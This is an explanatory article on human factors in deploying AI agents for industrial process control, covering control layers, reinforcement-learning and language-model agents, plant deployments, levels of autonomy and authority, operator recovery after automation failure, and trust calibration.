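# Human factors in designing trustworthy agentic AI for industrial systems

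## AI agents in industrial plants and the operator's job

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people work with machines, procedures and each other, and the practice of designing equipment and work to fit people's abilities and limits. In refineries, chemical plants and power stations, much of this work concerns the control room, where a few people supervise a process too large and fast to run by hand. Companies have begun to put AI agents into these plants. An agent is software that uses AI to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing actions and either carrying them out or proposing them. The operator is the person, not the company, who runs the process from the control room or the plant floor.

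A bad choice by an AI agent in a plant can spoil product, wreck a pump or even start a fire. Usually the operator has to notice the mistake and correct it. The operator's chance of doing so depends a great deal on design, including what the screens show and how easily a person can switch the agent off.

### The layers of plant control

A hypothetical reactor illustrates the layers. Two chemicals flow into a tank and react, giving off heat, and cooling water keeps the tank at 80°C. An alarm sounds at 88°C, and the reactor shuts down automatically at 95°C.

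The bottom layer consists of sensors and valves: a thermometer in the tank, a valve on the cooling-water line, another on the feed line. Above them, a local controller reads the thermometer, compares the reading with its setpoint (the target value that a controller tries to hold, here 80°C) and moves the cooling valve. Most controllers at this level use a formula called PID, for proportional–integral–derivative:

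$$u = K_p e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

Here $e$ is the gap between the measured temperature and the setpoint, and $u$ is how far to open the valve. The valve opening depends on the current gap, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. Engineers tune the three constants until the loop controls the temperature well. The arithmetic is simple, which helps in a control room because an operator who sees 83°C and rising can expect the valve to open further.

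The control room system, which engineers call a distributed control system (DCS), collects the readings from all these loops, shows them on the operator's screens and raises alarms. It also lets the operator change a setpoint, or take a loop out of automatic and position its valve by hand. The DCS and the local controllers together form the control system, the conventional equipment that holds temperatures, pressures and flows at their targets.

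Someone also has to choose the targets, for example by working out whether the reactor would earn more at 81°C or with 5% less feed while electricity is expensive. Many plants leave part of this to optimization software. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) treats this work as a separate layer called setpoint scheduling, which adjusts the targets to costs and demand. Between that layer and the PID loops, plants often use model predictive control, the best-known form of advanced process control (APC). It uses a mathematical model of the process to forecast the effect of several valve moves at once and picks the best sequence. Maintenance, planning and business software sit above these layers. Security specialists number the whole stack from 0 for field devices to 5 for business networks, a scheme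 known as the Purdue model.

The safety system is separate equipment that shuts the process down when it reaches a dangerous limit, whatever the operator or agent does. The reactor's safety system has its own thermometer, logic and valve, and it cuts the feed at 95°C. If it shared a thermometer with the controller, one fault could mislead the controller and disable the shutdown at the same time. But a safety system covers only the hazards that its engineers foresaw, and a shutdown interrupts production and restarting has its own risks, so operators work hard to avoid triggering it. If the reactor warms by one degree a minute, the operator has seven minutes between the alarm and the shutdown.

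The plant's engineers could let an agent adjust the cooling and the feed within limits they set. The agent could then lower the temperature by increasing the cooling or by reducing the feed, though reducing the feed also means less product. The width of those limits depends on how much authority the agent should have, where authority means what an agent or person may do without asking anyone.

### A normal shift and an upset

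A shift starts with a briefing from the outgoing crew about which pumps are under repair and what has been behaving oddly. The operator then watches trends, answers alarms, nudges setpoints when the feed changes or a laboratory sample drifts, and radios colleagues outside to check a valve or a noise. The process runs for long stretches without intervention, but operators also do repetitive manual work that was never automated. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators at the Yokkaichi plant of the Japanese rubber maker ENEOS Materials used to adjust two valves on one distillation column (a tower that separates liquids by boiling point) about every 15 minutes, which is about 96 times a day.

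An upset is a disturbance that pushes the process out of its normal range. Suppose the pump that supplies the reactor's cooling water begins to fail. At first the controller makes up for the weak flow by opening the valve, so the temperature hardly moves and doesn't reveal the problem. Once the valve is wide open, the controller can't compensate any further and the temperature climbs. The alarm at 88°C arrives among others for water pressure and flow. The operator has to work out which of them points to the cause, decide whether to cut the feed, send someone to start the spare pump and judge whether to shut down by hand, all in a few minutes and probably with the phone ringing. Real plants can have many more alarms than this. The control system at Romania's Petromidia refinery generated more than 2 million a month before a clean-up, according to the supplier Emerson's figures in Oil & Gas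 Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery*.

If the operator cuts the feed too late, a human factors specialist will want to know when the screen first showed the cooling valve fully open, how visible that was and what else demanded attention at the time. Carelessness is a poor explanation if most competent people would have missed the same sign. An AI agent might trim the feed as well as open the cooling valve, and so hold the temperature for longer than the controller could alone. That may be what the plant needs, but it may also mean that the operator first learns of the failing pump when both remedies are nearly used up.

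### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Conventional automation follows human-written rules. In the University of Stuttgart doctoral thesis *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) uses "automaton" only for such systems, which work in closed and predictable conditions. Xia uses "autonomous system" for one that reasons about its objective at runtime in partly unpredictable conditions. Two quite different technologies are now called agents in industry, and they pose different problems for an operator.

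Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the software receives the state of the process $x_t$ (temperatures, levels, flows) and selects a control action $u_t$. The process then moves to a new state $x_{t+1}$, and the step incurs a cost $\phi_t$. As Bloor and colleagues set the problem out, training searches for a policy $\pi$, a rule leading from states to actions, that minimizes the expected total cost:

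$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \phi_t(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1})\right]$$

For the reactor, engineers might train the agent to minimize the price of the cooling water plus a penalty for every degree away from 80°C. After enough simulated runs, its policy does this well, though no engineer wrote the rule it follows. The trained agent may then move valves directly or change the setpoints of the PID loops below it.

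The operator may therefore see unfamiliar actions. A PID loop adds cooling when the tank is hot, whereas a trained policy might cut the feed while the temperature is still at 80°C, because in simulation a certain pattern of flows usually came before a rise. This could look like a malfunction even if it is correct. The policy is also trained only to minimize the cost function, so if the engineers left valve wear out of that function, the agent will not limit its use of the valve to reduce wear. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute in Nara developed one such algorithm with the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, said in a Yokogawa release (2023) that designing the reward function (the cost function with its sign reversed) is the key to the method.

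Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning also does not by itself guarantee that a process stays stable or settles exactly at its setpoint. The usual way of building limits into training enforces them only on average. They judge this insufficient for most engineering systems, since a policy can respect a temperature limit on average and still exceed it at times. Some research designs therefore keep the conventional controller and have the agent tune it or supply its setpoints.

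### Agents built on large language models

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text in response to text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software. Xia describes how this software combines a task, a description of the plant's current state and a set of standing instructions into one input for the model, then converts the model's answer into a command that a machine can execute. A digital twin, a software replica kept in sync with the real equipment, supplies the current state and provides functions, called tools, that the agent can use.

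If an operator asks why the reactor's temperature is slowly rising, an agent of this kind might fetch a day of water-flow readings, find a maintenance note about the pump, run a simulation, propose cutting the feed by 10% and explain why in plain language. A PID loop can't do any of this. In case studies, Xia's prototypes planned production tasks and issued commands, a high proportion of which were correct. The limitations Xia lists include the continued need for people to intervene in safety-critical conditions and the dependence on an accurate digital representation. If the digital twin lists the spare pump as available when it is dismantled in the workshop, the plan will be wrong however good the model is.

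One difference an operator will notice is that a language model may give two different diagnoses when asked the same question twice. A trained reinforcement-learning policy can run so that the same readings always produce the same action. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, explains that developers of language models usually build in randomness so that the same input does not always produce the same response.

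The fluent language is probably the more troublesome new feature. Operators can see a PID loop going wrong on the trend display, as an oscillating temperature or a valve stuck at 100%. But a language model can give the wrong cause in a well-written paragraph with the right equipment numbers, and operators can't detect the error from the quality of the prose.

CISA and its partners place predictive machine learning at the levels that run the plant and language models typically at the business levels. Emerson's newest agents, described in Processing Magazine's *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026), follow this division. They help engineers with process simulations and planners with crude-oil purchases, away from live control. But the division is becoming less clear. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports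 that Honeywell now sells a control-room assistant that uses language models to warn operators of coming alarms.

### What plants have installed

The two-valve column at ENEOS Materials has the longest record. Engineers trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a simulator made from plant data, and trained it further whenever its behavior was hard to explain. For six months, operators reviewed the agent's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The agent then controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. Existing alarms and interlocks (automatic logic that blocks or forces an action under set conditions) stayed active, and operators could stop the agent. In early 2022, it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover.

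Yokogawa reported a measured 40% reduction in steam use compared with manual control. The figure is the company's own and covers only the steam previously used to hold the liquid level in one column, not the plant's total energy use. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that the agent had run for more than four years without model-related problems, according to an article Control Global published with Yokogawa's support. Both companies have an interest in presenting the agent as a success, but it has stayed in service through four years of shutdowns and restarts, so it is presumably worth keeping.

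In a larger project at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated agents directly control the acid gas removal unit, which washes hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with a liquid called amine and then uses steam to clean the amine for reuse. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, such units are hard to control because of changes in the incoming gas and heat effects. Yokogawa (2025) reports that its engineers trained and evaluated the agents on a simulator of the plant, then introduced them section by section in three phases. They connected the agents to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions.

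Yokogawa reported savings of 10% to 15% in amine and steam and around 5% in electricity. It called these initial results from an evaluation still under way, and gave neither the baseline nor the length of the measurement. The figures were measured in a live plant, but outsiders cannot check them. The company also reported a "significant decrease" in manual intervention by operators, without a number. That is the most interesting result in the announcement for human factors, but Yokogawa did not specify which interventions disappeared and which remained.

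More operators will soon encounter agents of this kind. Yokogawa's Japanese-language release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of the company's control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard. It has been on sale since November 19, 2026.

Honeywell's trial at Borouge's Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi has had at least as much publicity, but much less evidence is available from it. Borouge announced in January that a proof of concept in a live production environment was complete. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) lists up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs, but these are "potential" gains, not measured ones. In June Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, the product behind the trial, with agents that act "on behalf of the operator"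 to resolve abnormal situations, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. The June release includes one measured figure, predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead of alarms. That figure probably does not come from Ruwais, because Automation World had given the same one in April for pilots of the assistant at Chevron and TotalEnergies.

Neither announcement specifies which actions the agents took in the live plant or how often operators overruled them. Honeywell did say that it wants agents to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced people run plants as veterans do. If that happens, the operator who must step in when an agent fails will be less experienced and responsible for more equipment.

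Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, is taking a more cautious approach at Marl and Antwerp. Its AI models recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before changing anything. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, a journal paper published by the company's researchers in October 2026 reported that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on the models. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the larger claims from Fadhili and Ruwais lack even a published method. Evonik is also developing automatic transfer of the results to its control systems, which would remove or at least change the operator's review. At the Dangote refinery in Nigeria, Honeywell has so far only announced a plan. Chemical Processing's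 *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* gives the company's preliminary estimate of the benefit as $60 million a year at full capacity.

Some commentary on industrial agents relies on research about a different subject, software engineering. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a study led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about using language-model tools to write, review and test code. Seven companies had got no further than regular use of assistants, four gave agents bounded tasks, and one ran several agents together. The obstacles were scattered documentation, poor performance on proprietary material, confidentiality, and outputs too variable to certify. A TechTarget article about factories and plants argues that industrial agents do more coordinating than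 controlling. It cites an unnamed "2026 qualitative study of industrial AI adoption" with very similar findings, which is most likely this one.

That description may well be right for language-model agents, and variable output should also be hard to certify in plants, where no test suite can try out a valve movement before it happens. But the Chalmers interviews contain no evidence about control rooms. The agents at Yokkaichi and Fadhili are not language-model agents, and they already control the process themselves.

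## Autonomy and authority: what the agent may do without asking

Suppliers may call an agent autonomous because it is skilled, because it works unsupervised, or because it is allowed to move valves. An agent can have any of these properties without the others, and a plant that confuses them may let an agent control a valve because it made an impressive diagnosis.

This section distinguishes capability, autonomy, authority and responsibility. Capability is what the agent can do and how well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. Authority is permission to act without asking. Responsibility is the duty to see that something goes right and to answer for it if it doesn't.

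An agent can have capability, autonomy or authority without the other two. In the 80°C reactor, a very capable agent might trace a slow temperature rise to the failing water pump and work out the right cut in feed, but it has only capability if it runs only when the operator calls it up and the control system rejects every command it sends. A mediocre agent has only autonomy if it runs day and night and picks its own readings and simulations but can't operate a valve. A ten-line script has only authority if the operator has to start it but it may then cut the feed by any amount without asking again. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) describes the same distinction among agents that look after computer services. An agent with read-only access becomes more capable when it selects its own diagnostic queries, but it still can't change anything.

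Responsibility applies differently to an agent, because an agent can't answer to a manager or a court for a burnt-out pump. A plant's procedures can still assign it a duty, even one it can't perform, such as monitoring cooling-water flow when no flow meter sends it data. The problem is worse when a human operator must answer for the reactor all night but may not overrule the agent.

Some of the confusion arises because "autonomy" has two everyday senses, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) separate in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. One is self-sufficiency, as when a robot vacuum cleans a room without help. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which the Mars rover had little of because NASA engineers controlled it tightly. A supplier's demonstration mostly shows how self-sufficient an agent is, and the plant decides how much self-directedness to allow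 it.

### Ten levels, then four functions

The best-known scale of automation comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely controlling underwater robots. Engineers usually see a condensed version with ten levels, which is applied here to a possible cut in the reactor's feed.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator works out what to do and does it, without help |
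| 2 | The agent lists all the options |
| 3 | The agent lists a few options |
| 4 | The agent recommends one option |
| 5 | The agent makes the cut if the operator approves |
| 6 | The agent makes the cut unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | The agent makes the cut and then always informs the operator |
| 8 | The agent makes the cut and informs the operator only if asked |
| 9 | The agent makes the cut and itself determines whether to inform the operator |
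| 10 | The agent decides and acts, ignoring the operator |

Authority passes to the agent between levels 5 and 6, because a level 5 agent acts only if the operator approves, while a level 6 agent acts unless the operator objects. If the operator is on the phone with a mechanic when the reactor reaches 88°C, the level 5 agent waits and the temperature keeps rising. The level 6 agent cuts the feed, whether or not that is the right decision. From level 7 to level 9, the agent's power over the feed stays the same and only its reporting changes, so the scale measures at least two things, authority and reporting.

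Sheridan and Verplank intended their table of levels for a narrow use. As Johnson and colleagues point out, its title limited it to a single elemental step in a decision, and other researchers later applied it to whole jobs. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan later explained that nobody should have read the levels as a prescription for designing automation.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale of automation with separate scales for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Designers choose a level on each scale, then judge each choice mainly by its effect on people, including workload and loss of skill, and after that by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

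Suppose the engineers let the reactor agent adjust the cooling valve within limits but leave the feed to the operator. The agent gathers and analyses readings by itself, so it rates high on both functions. For the cooling valve, it also rates high on deciding and acting. For the feed, it recommends one cut, which the operator enters, so it rates in the middle on deciding and lowest on acting. A single rating for the whole agent would hide this difference between the valve and the feed, which is the difference that matters most to the operator on shift.

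The model also clarifies what changed at Yokkaichi when the ENEOS agent went from recommending valve settings to controlling the valves itself. The agent gathered and analyzed information as before, but it now also made the final decision and carried it out.

### Scales made for AI agents

Several recent scales for AI agents again use a single number to rate them. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) ranks industrial agents from tool assistance to self-evolution and treats each level of capability as also a level of autonomy. On such a scale, an agent that gets better at diagnosis moves up toward independent action even if no one has decided that it should.

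Feng and colleagues grade the user's role instead: operator (in their sense, whoever directs the agent), collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. They take one agent with the same tools through all five levels, which shows that a developer can choose the level without changing the model.

The scale closest to plant work comes from ExxonMobil. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, grade every agent twice, from C1 to C5 for what it can do and from A1 to A5 for what the company allows. At A1, the agent performs a bounded task when a person calls it. At A2, it advises and people carry out every action. At A3, it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to undo it or a way to limit the harm. At A4, people set goals and limits in advance but don't approve individual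 actions. At A5, they set only policy. Reviewers assess capability first, which limits how much permission the agent can have. They then choose a permission level by weighing the possible damage, whether people can reverse it and who would be accountable.

One of the company's systems helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who have about 20,000 unstructured reports to review each year. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3, capable of planning and using tools, but the company limits it to A2 because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a mistake in sizing equipment can't be undone once the equipment is in the well. Another agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 and runs at A3 because its repairs are reversible, but an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data.

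Here too, the reactor agent's grade depends on the action. The feed is A2, and the cooling valve is A4, or A3 if the limits and the safety system count as ways of containing harm. Zheng and colleagues cite commands to a chemical process as their example of actions that people can't reverse, which is too sweeping for this reactor. The operator can undo a slight widening of the cooling valve within a minute or so, but can't recover product spoiled by prolonged overcooling. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of each action, which depends on how practical it is to undo and not on who authorised it. Judging each action separately suits a plant better than applying one verdict to the whole industry.

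The ExxonMobil scale also fits language-model agents better than it fits the agents that now control plants. A reinforcement-learning policy that moves two valves doesn't plan in words or call tools, so it would probably rate C1 or C2. The published table caps such systems at A1 or A2, which means they may act only on request or only advise. Yet the agent at Yokkaichi has moved its valves for years. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may deserve more freedom within a tight scope, which is a better guide for process control than their table.

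### The objection from interdependence

Johnson and colleagues think that defining the levels of autonomy better would not be enough. Levels describe how independent the machine is, but most of the difficulty in joint work comes from how the person and the machine depend on each other during the task.

A level 3 agent can largely make a decision even though it only shortens the list of options. This happens if it lists a feed cut and extra cooling but leaves out the spare pump, and the operator has no other view of the options. Johnson and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that higher levels don't reliably give the agent more power. They also note that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The reactor's PID loop, for example, is fully autonomous at moving one valve.

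The scale also leaves out the work an operator does between decisions. Its levels read like a sequence in which the agent proposes, the person responds and the agent acts. But a veto at level 6 works only if the operator has been following the process all along. When engineers automate one part of a job, they change the rest of it, often by adding something to monitor.

As an alternative, Johnson and colleagues list, for each function in a task, what each party depends on the other for. When the agent proposes a feed cut, the operator depends on it for the reasons and some indication of confidence. The agent depends on the operator for facts that aren't in the database, such as that the spare pump is in pieces in the workshop. Some of the dependence is optional. A good colleague would mention that the cooling valve has gone from 40% to 85% open, although an agent could hold 80°C without mentioning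 it.

Practitioners have also had trouble with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had trained pilots in a strict hierarchy of automation levels. Several airlines later dropped the hierarchy because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that don't fit it. At a 2014 workshop on drilling automation, an engineer from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did. Jamieson and Skraaning report similar trouble in the process industries, where protections, controllers and scripts overlap.

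*Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal critique, argues that describing AI in terms of levels of autonomy leads regulators to focus on the model's supposed independence rather than on the developer's decisions about which functions the model may call.

Levels of autonomy seem useful for setting permissions, which have to be definite. When the agent sends a command to the feed valve, the control system must either accept or reject it, and an analysis of teamwork can't determine which. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses levels for this limited purpose. Its scale runs from observing only, through acting after approval, to acting alone within set limits and delegating to other agents. It separates whether an agent may take part in an action from how independently it may do so. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defends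 stages and levels as a design aid, with adjustments to the original model.

For the reactor, the engineers could attach the levels to actions:

| Action | Without asking | With approval | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cooling valve | Up to 10 percentage points in 10 minutes | Larger moves | – |
| Change the feed | – | Cuts of up to 10% | Increases above 82°C |
| Start the spare pump | – | After a check that nobody is working on it | – |
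| Change alarm or shutdown limits | – | – | Any change |

A programmer can enforce this table, and an operator can learn it in a few minutes. It doesn't cover what the agent should report while it uses up its ten points of valve travel. To decide that, the engineers need the kind of analysis that Johnson and colleagues propose, and they could easily forget to do it once they have the table.

### What happens to people as automation increases

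Giving the agent more to do should make the plant run better until the agent fails, and then the operator may cope worse. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant either a higher level of automation within one of the four functions or automation that extended to a later function, such as deciding as well as analysing.

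The team could not average the results directly because the experiments measured too many different things. Instead, they ranked the conditions within each experiment and computed Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if more automation always went with a higher score, −1 if it always went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
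| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two results support the prediction, which these researchers call the lumberjack effect because a higher tree falls harder. The workload result is borderline, and in two of the experiments workload clearly rose with automation.

The team then looked separately at six experiments that had compared help with understanding a situation against help with choosing an action. In these, the correlations were stronger, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both from the same Berlin group, because the others had no recovery score. The result gives designers reason to be careful about letting an agent advise on actions as well as the diagnosis, but it is weak support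 for a rule against doing so.

A bigger worry is that, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out, 14 of the 18 experiments used only students, and one of the other four used military staff working outside their expertise. A student with a few hours' practice on a laboratory task may not respond to a failure the way a refinery operator with 15 years on the unit would.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports on licensed nuclear crews who worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room and the plant it controls. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it was predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure didn't appear.

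*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defending the lumberjack effect, appeared within months. It observed that the failure in the simulator was a plant valve that didn't close. The software that guided crews through the procedures kept working, so it would not be surprising if more automation did no harm. The study also did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop as automation increased.

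The point about the valve is persuasive, but the process industries have no good test of it either way, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the question is open for real work settings. Until someone tests experienced plant crews with an agent that fails, an engineer would be prudent to assume that operators will recover more slowly when the failed agent chooses actions than when it only explains the situation.

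### The argument for extending authority in steps

Industry's response to this uncertainty is to extend agents' authority gradually. In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Ford (2026) presents Honeywell's case that an agent should begin by giving operators earlier warnings, then take on more within clear limits, with each step supplying evidence for the next. Ford considers the trial at Borouge, where an agent corrected abnormal situations with little oversight, the furthest along this path. The idea also has support outside industrial settings. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 staff at a large technology company who had an AI agent in their team chats, and found a general sense that the agent should earn its autonomy progressively.

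Written out, the argument needs three premises:

1. Good performance at one step predicts good performance at the next.
2. If the agent has rare but serious failures, the trials will reveal them.
3. If something goes wrong, the plant can take the authority back.

The first premise holds well in some cases and badly in others. At Yokkaichi, the agent made the same kind of choice about the same two valves before and after it gained control, so the six months of reviewed recommendations closely resembled its later work. Even there, operators entered only the recommendations they accepted, so the review couldn't show how the process would have responded to the rejected ones.

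The evidence carries over less well when the next step calls for a different skill. Ford cites the alarm predictions that Honeywell's assistant made at a TotalEnergies refinery. These are good evidence of how well the assistant forecasts, but hardly any evidence that it would choose the right valve and move it by the right amount.

The agent and the plant may also change between steps. DNV (2026) argues that a one-time check can't be enough when developers update models and operating conditions shift. DNV sells assurance services, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that cap an agent's autonomy and lapse if its tools or surroundings change. On that principle, a reactor agent that gained access to the feed valve would have to qualify again, even if it had handled the cooling well.

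The second premise is the weakest, and arithmetic is enough to show why. Suppose the agent makes 300 interventions in a trial and none of them fails. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the interventions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest failure rate that the trial leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

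$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

An agent that completes a trial of 300 interventions without a failure could still have a failure rate of one in a hundred. At the pace of the old manual work at Yokkaichi, about 96 adjustments a day, that would mean roughly one failure a day. Stronger assurance takes far more data, and the time needed to collect it depends on how often the relevant situation arises.

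| Interventions without failure | Failure rate still possible | Time at 96 a day | Time at one upset a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 hours | 10 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 3 days | 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 month | 58 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 months | 577 years |

At that pace, the 35 days without a takeover at Yokkaichi would come to about 3,400 adjustments, which is a respectable record for ordinary operation. But the calculation assumes that future conditions will resemble those of the trial. If 290 of the reactor agent's 300 interventions were routine trims and ten were responses to lost cooling, the plant has only ten tests of the agent in an emergency, and its failure rate there could still be as high as 26%. The count is also wrong if some failures go unnoticed.

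There is a good case for stepwise authority when it covers small moves within tight limits. If the worst result of a bad trim is a little wasted steam, a 1% failure rate may be acceptable, and the safety system provides a backup in any case. This argument doesn't extend to rare, large interventions, where a supplier would most like to show what the agent can do.

An agent's permission to act is easy to revoke. Zheng and colleagues designed their scheme so that a company can return an agent from A3 to A2 without reassessing its capability. But revoking permission doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and someone has to take over its work immediately. Mica Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes how operators become less able to take over as automation becomes more reliable. A shortage of staff can also prevent a takeover. If a plant has doubled each operator's equipment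 because the agent handles two columns, it can't find another operator quickly enough when it switches the agent off.

### Trials with real crews

A full simulator can help with the second premise because it produces rare events on demand. The reactor's cooling pump might fail once in several years, but a simulator can reproduce that failure four times in one morning. The test team can also make the agent fail, which would be irresponsible on a live unit, and can watch the operator and the agent together. Observing both matters because an agent might respond correctly to lost cooling and still confuse the crew so much that they reverse its action.

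Nuclear plants have an established form of this test. Human factors reviews in the United States include a step called integrated system validation, which tests the complete control room design, including its screens, alarms, procedures and staffing. Crews like those who will run the plant use the design in a high-fidelity simulator, in scenarios that cover normal operation, equipment and instrument failures, and accidents. The designers set pass criteria beforehand, and if a crew misses one, the designers have to find the cause and deal with it. The US regulator, the NRC, also draws on experiments with licensed operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, a database of training scenarios, and laboratory studies of novices.

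In a version for the reactor, the pump might weaken slowly while the agent compensates, so that the temperature stays near 80°C and the only clue is the valve position. Another run could give the agent readings from a drifting thermometer, or stop the agent halfway through an upset. The team would record when the crew noticed, what they thought was happening and whether they cut the feed before 95°C. The team should also run the scenarios without the agent to tell whether it helped.

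Engineers who validate a learning agent on the simulator they trained it on will overestimate its performance if the simulator's model of the process is wrong, because the agent learned its policy from the same flawed model. This is less of a problem for older automation. A separately built model would be a fairer test, but an expensive one. Crews in simulator trials also know they are being tested and expect trouble, unlike an operator on a night shift after months without an incident.

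The samples are still small. Even if all eight crews handle the failed pump correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as 31% by the earlier formula. But if three of the eight fail to notice the cooling valve slowly opening, the engineers have found a design fault before giving the agent control of the valve.

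## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

After a plant has given an agent authority over the cooling valve, the operator on shift can still leave the agent on or take the valve back, and can accept a proposed feed cut or check it first. Psychologists and engineers have studied such choices since the 1980s, mostly under the name of trust. In ordinary use, the word does not distinguish between an attitude, a reason for the attitude and a behavior.

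*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition most later studies have adopted, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the agent and its surroundings that would justify this attitude, such as a low error rate, reliable sensors and limits that work. Reliance is the operator's behavior in letting the agent act or accepting its advice without checking.

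Operators' trust in an agent, their reliance on it and its trustworthiness often don't match. Suppose two people have called in sick, and the reactor operator is also minding the distillation columns. This operator saw the agent overcool the tank last week and doesn't trust it, but leaves it on all night because nobody else is free to trim the valve. On the next shift, an operator who trusts the agent switches it off for two hours to keep in practice. A third operator distrusts a trustworthy agent because an earlier one from another supplier was bad. Operators can also come to trust a language-model agent because its diagnoses are well written, even though they are based on an outdated digital twin.

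Operators at Yokkaichi went 35 days without manually taking over from the agent, which shows that they relied on it. They may have trusted it, or they may have been busy or under instruction to leave it alone. The log can't distinguish these reasons, so a company that wants to know whether its operators trust the agent has to ask them.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the plant is using it for that.

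For the reactor agent, performance might be three months of holding the tank within half a degree of 80°C. Process would include the fact that it reads one thermometer and has no data on whether the spare pump is available. Purpose would include the fact that its engineers trained it for a single product. If the plant starts making a second product that needs 86°C, the agent's record will still be impressive, but it comes from a different job. An operator who trusts the agent only because of its record has no warning of this. Lee and See also expect trust with a single basis to be more fragile than trust with several.

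According to Lee and See, people weigh these grounds partly through careful analysis, but they also judge by category and reputation, and by feeling, which influences their reasoning more than their reasoning influences it. Reputation can override experience. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumor that understated the false alarm rate cancelled this effect.

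Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the agent's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

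Trust should match the agent's capability in particular situations as well as on average, so Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. If the agent's diagnoses are right 95% of the time with good sensor data and 60% of the time with poor data, an operator whose trust hardly differs between the two has poor resolution. Specificity means that trust applies to a particular function at a particular time. An operator might trust the agent to control the cooling valve but not the feed, and might trust it less while a technician recalibrates the thermometer.

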